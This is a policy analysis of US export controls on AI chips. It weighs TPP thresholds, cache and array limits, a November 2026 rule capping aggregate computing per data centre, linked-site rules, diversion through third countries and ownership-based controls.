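
By itself, such a cap would classify existing chips poorly. Google's first tensor processor has a single array of 65,536 multipliers and a TPP of about 740. Nvidia's H100 has 528 separate matrix units, each of which completes 512 16-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle. A cap of 1,000 per array would cover the Google chip but miss the H100, even though the H100's TPP is about 21 times as high.

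A cache limit has the same problem. One that covered the H100, which has 50 megabytes of shared cache, would also cover Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has 72, and some AMD server CPUs, which have more than 1,000. Cache or array limits would therefore have to apply only above some level of TPP, and the combined rule would be harder to explain than either part.

Packaging affects limits on array size and cache size differently. An array sits on one die, so its size does not depend on how many dies the package holds, and BIS would not have to decide where the integrated circuit ends. However, a package could contain any number of permitted arrays. The amount of cache depends on whether BIS counts the whole package or each die. The MI300X has 256 megabytes of cache on its four input/output dies, or 64 on each, so it would exceed a 100-megabyte limit if BIS counted the package, but not if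 it counted each die.

The designer knows all these figures, but a customs officer or reseller often would not. A laboratory with a working chip can estimate cache size by timing reads as a program uses more data. Array size is harder to measure from outside, and designers could argue about whether two connected grids are one array. The government also hasn't yet collected much of the data it would need to set such limits. A June amendment (US House of Representatives, 2026) would order an assessment of Chinese AI chips covering bandwidth, die size, transistor count and process node, among other features, but it sets no limits on them.

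### Counting a whole data centre

The November 2026 rule adds up TPP across a data centre. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Most full servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 759 | 94 eight-chip servers |
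| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 222 | 25 to 27 eight-chip servers |

BIS had already used aggregate TPP in its January 2025 rule, which gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota to about 50,000 high-end GPUs. That is 15,800 TPP per GPU, the TPP of an H100. The new limit is about 1.5% of that quota, but it applies to a data centre's work for certain customers instead of to a country.

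The limit still allows a developer to train a model like DeepSeek V3, though slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, whose combined TPP of about 32 million is 2.7 times the limit, and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same efficiency, the 759 H800s that fit under the limit would need about five months. Training a leading model of 2026 takes far more computing, so the limit would be a real obstacle.

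The count uses TPP, which doesn't account for memory. The 759 H200s allowed under the limit have a combined memory bandwidth of about 3.6 million gigabytes a second. The 200 to 222 B300s allowed have at most half that, because their fast 4-bit arithmetic gives each chip a higher TPP and fewer fit under the limit. A customer who mainly wants to run models could do better with the older H200s.

The operator can best check the total because it knows what it has installed and which customers pay for it. Outsiders would struggle to do so, because ninety-five H100 servers draw just under a megawatt at full load, too little to stand out in a satellite image or on a regional power grid. The exporter depends on what the operator tells it, although the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires "robust due diligence" on customers' direct and indirect owners.

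### Whether chiplets still matter

When a threshold applies to a whole data centre, how a designer divides the silicon makes no difference. A B200 contributes 36,000 to the total, and its two dies would together contribute the same if Nvidia sold them separately. Nobody has to decide whether eight modules on a baseboard are one integrated circuit or eight, or measure the area of a stacked die.

Whether a chip counts still depends on its packaging, because the rule includes only items already under 3A090, 4A090 or the related .z paragraphs. For example, the package of four A100 dies with 103 working processor blocks has a TPP of about 4,760 and stays outside 3A090. A data centre with 3,000 of these packages would have 14.3 million TPP, but none of it would count under the rule. If the maker enabled one more block per package, each would have a TPP of about 4,807 and fall under 3A090.a, which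 would put the data centre well over the limit.

BIS could close this gap by counting every processor above a low minimum, perhaps a TPP of 500. But then a large enough group of ordinary server CPUs would also exceed the limit, and operators would have to keep records on much more equipment.

Aggregate limits also need to specify when chips are counted. According to SIA, the 2025 quotas would have counted the same dies against a country's allowance each time they moved to another stage of production. If a company shipped 10,000 dies with a TPP of 20,000 each to a packager in Malaysia, then to a tester, a warehouse and a server maker there, each move would count as 200 million TPP. The four moves would total 800 million, exceeding Malaysia's quota of 790 million even if every finished chip later left the country. The November rule mostly avoids this problem because it counts chips in use.

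SIA's other complaint applies to any fixed total. Some of its members had raised the TPP of their products nearly fourfold in two years. If that continued for two years after the B200, about 83 chips would reach the November limit, and a rule aimed at large clusters would also cover small ones. Whether that is a fault depends on the rule's purpose. Those 83 chips could do as much arithmetic as 333 B200s, but they would be a much smaller share of the computing power that leading developers use.

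### Linked data centres and new ways to split

The rule adds together the TPP of "linked data centres" to stop operators from dividing a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites whose connections let them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. An operator with 300 H100s for Chinese customers at each of three sites has 4.7 million TPP at each and 14.2 million in total. It needs a licence only if the sites operate as one.

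Most large cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so it matters to them which sites count as linked. If all three features are necessary, an operator that shares work between sites but keeps separate data could argue that the sites are not linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest. It also recommends that industry comment on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power.

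The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. It refers in one place to computing provided to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Five Chinese firms that each rent 200 H100s from the same data centre would be far below the limit separately but above it together. The purpose of the rule and Morrison Foerster's summary both suggest that the limit applies to the combined total.

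A customer can still divide its demand between unrelated operators. Five operators could each provide 700 H100s, for a total TPP of about 55 million, without any of them reaching the limit. Training one model across five sites would be slow unless the software exchanged data rarely. Answering users' requests is much easier to divide, since each request can go to any free site. The rule might treat the sites as linked if the customer's software joined them closely enough, but each operator would see only its own part.

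The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, allows another kind of split, by time, because the same GPUs can train a recommender system in the morning and a language model in the afternoon. An operator would have to monitor what its customers run, or at least get binding promises from them about it, to know which hours count.

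Regulators could also base controls on where chips are located. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. No chip leaves the country in that case, so a rule based on exports and foreign transfers would not apply.

Early evidence suggests that the rule has still had an effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays the research firm's figure of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also reports that the firm expects Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas. They would then be using foreign data centres for the work that is easiest to spread over small sites. The figure covers only the first weeks, and some customers may return once operators have licences or clearer advice.

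Lawyers have focused on what the rule implies about past remote access. Data centres already above the limit must get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Yet *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing such access. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about those earlier arrangements contestable. An operator that relied on earlier advice that remote access was allowed therefore has reason to seek a licence without conceding wrongdoing.

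### Who designs, packages and buys the chip

A rule can also depend on the companies involved instead of the hardware. BIS already does this with its approved designers and OSATs, and with the licence requirement for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country. A rule based only on the identity of the maker and the buyer would not require a score for a multi-die package.

Suppliers can check company registers and shareholder lists, and governments can add intelligence that suppliers lack. But a buyer's ownership can be as hard to classify as a chip. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that such subsidiaries might have been able to buy Nvidia's latest chips without licences for 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed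 whether there had ever been a gap. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Tokyo before ordering chips would also be hard to classify, even if its engineers stayed in Beijing.

Checking the first buyer also reveals little about who ends up with the chips. Nanos and colleagues compared trade records and found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia appear in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. Servers arriving by these routes were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests many contained AI chips. The category also includes ordinary servers, and customs values don't show whether a shipment had a licence, so the comparison is better evidence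 that diversion occurs than of its exact size.

An identity test tends to make the opposite errors from a performance test. It catches a Chinese company's phone chip but misses an accelerator bought through a convincing front company. It can also favor large firms, because one with a compliance department gets onto an approved list more easily than a new firm does.

Congress has considered relaxing controls, as well as tightening them, based on who owns the chips. Under AI OVERWATCH, a "trusted United States person" could send chips to most countries without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. It would need annual audits or attestations, entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it in total, and it could not keep most of its aggregate TPP outside the United States. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*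 (Stan, 2026), the November rule has a simpler exemption in the five countries it added, for US-headquartered companies that file monthly reports.

### The options compared

| What the rule tests | Who can check it | Effect of joining dies | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and link bandwidth | Anyone with a datasheet | More memory stacks raise the total | Server CPUs, perhaps switches | Memory spread over many packages |
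| Cache or array size | The designer, sometimes a laboratory | None for arrays; depends on the unit for cache | Slow chips with large arrays | Fast chips with many small arrays |
| TPP of a data centre | The operator | None, if the package is under 3A090 | Small clusters as chips get faster | Uncontrolled chips; demand split between operators |
| Companies involved | Suppliers and governments | None | Phone and car chips | Front companies and resale |

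Bandwidth limits would be the most effective way to control the H20 and weak processors packaged with fast memory, and they require the least new information. A limit on a data centre's total computing power is better suited to rented computing, which no chip threshold can control. Architectural limits look the least ready for use, because the models that support them cover hypothetical designs and the figures are hard to verify.

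### The case for keeping TPP

All the bills and the November rule keep TPP and add to it, partly because an exporter can calculate it from a datasheet. The formula is simple enough that Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* explains it in a single clause. In 2025, SIA asked for rules that are "simple and straightforward" for companies to follow and for BIS to enforce, and TPP fits that description better than most of the alternatives.

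TPP also gives different rules a common unit. BIS can add the TPP of an AMD accelerator to that of an Nvidia one and compare the sum with a limit for a data centre or a country, which it can't usefully do with cache sizes or array dimensions. Even rules based on the buyer's identity usually rely on TPP to decide which products require a background check, since otherwise a Chinese-owned hotel would need a US licence for its office computers.

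The argument is strongest for finished chips, which have datasheets. It is much weaker for wafers from unlisted designers because foundries and OSATs, as SIA pointed out, have no specifications they may rely on.
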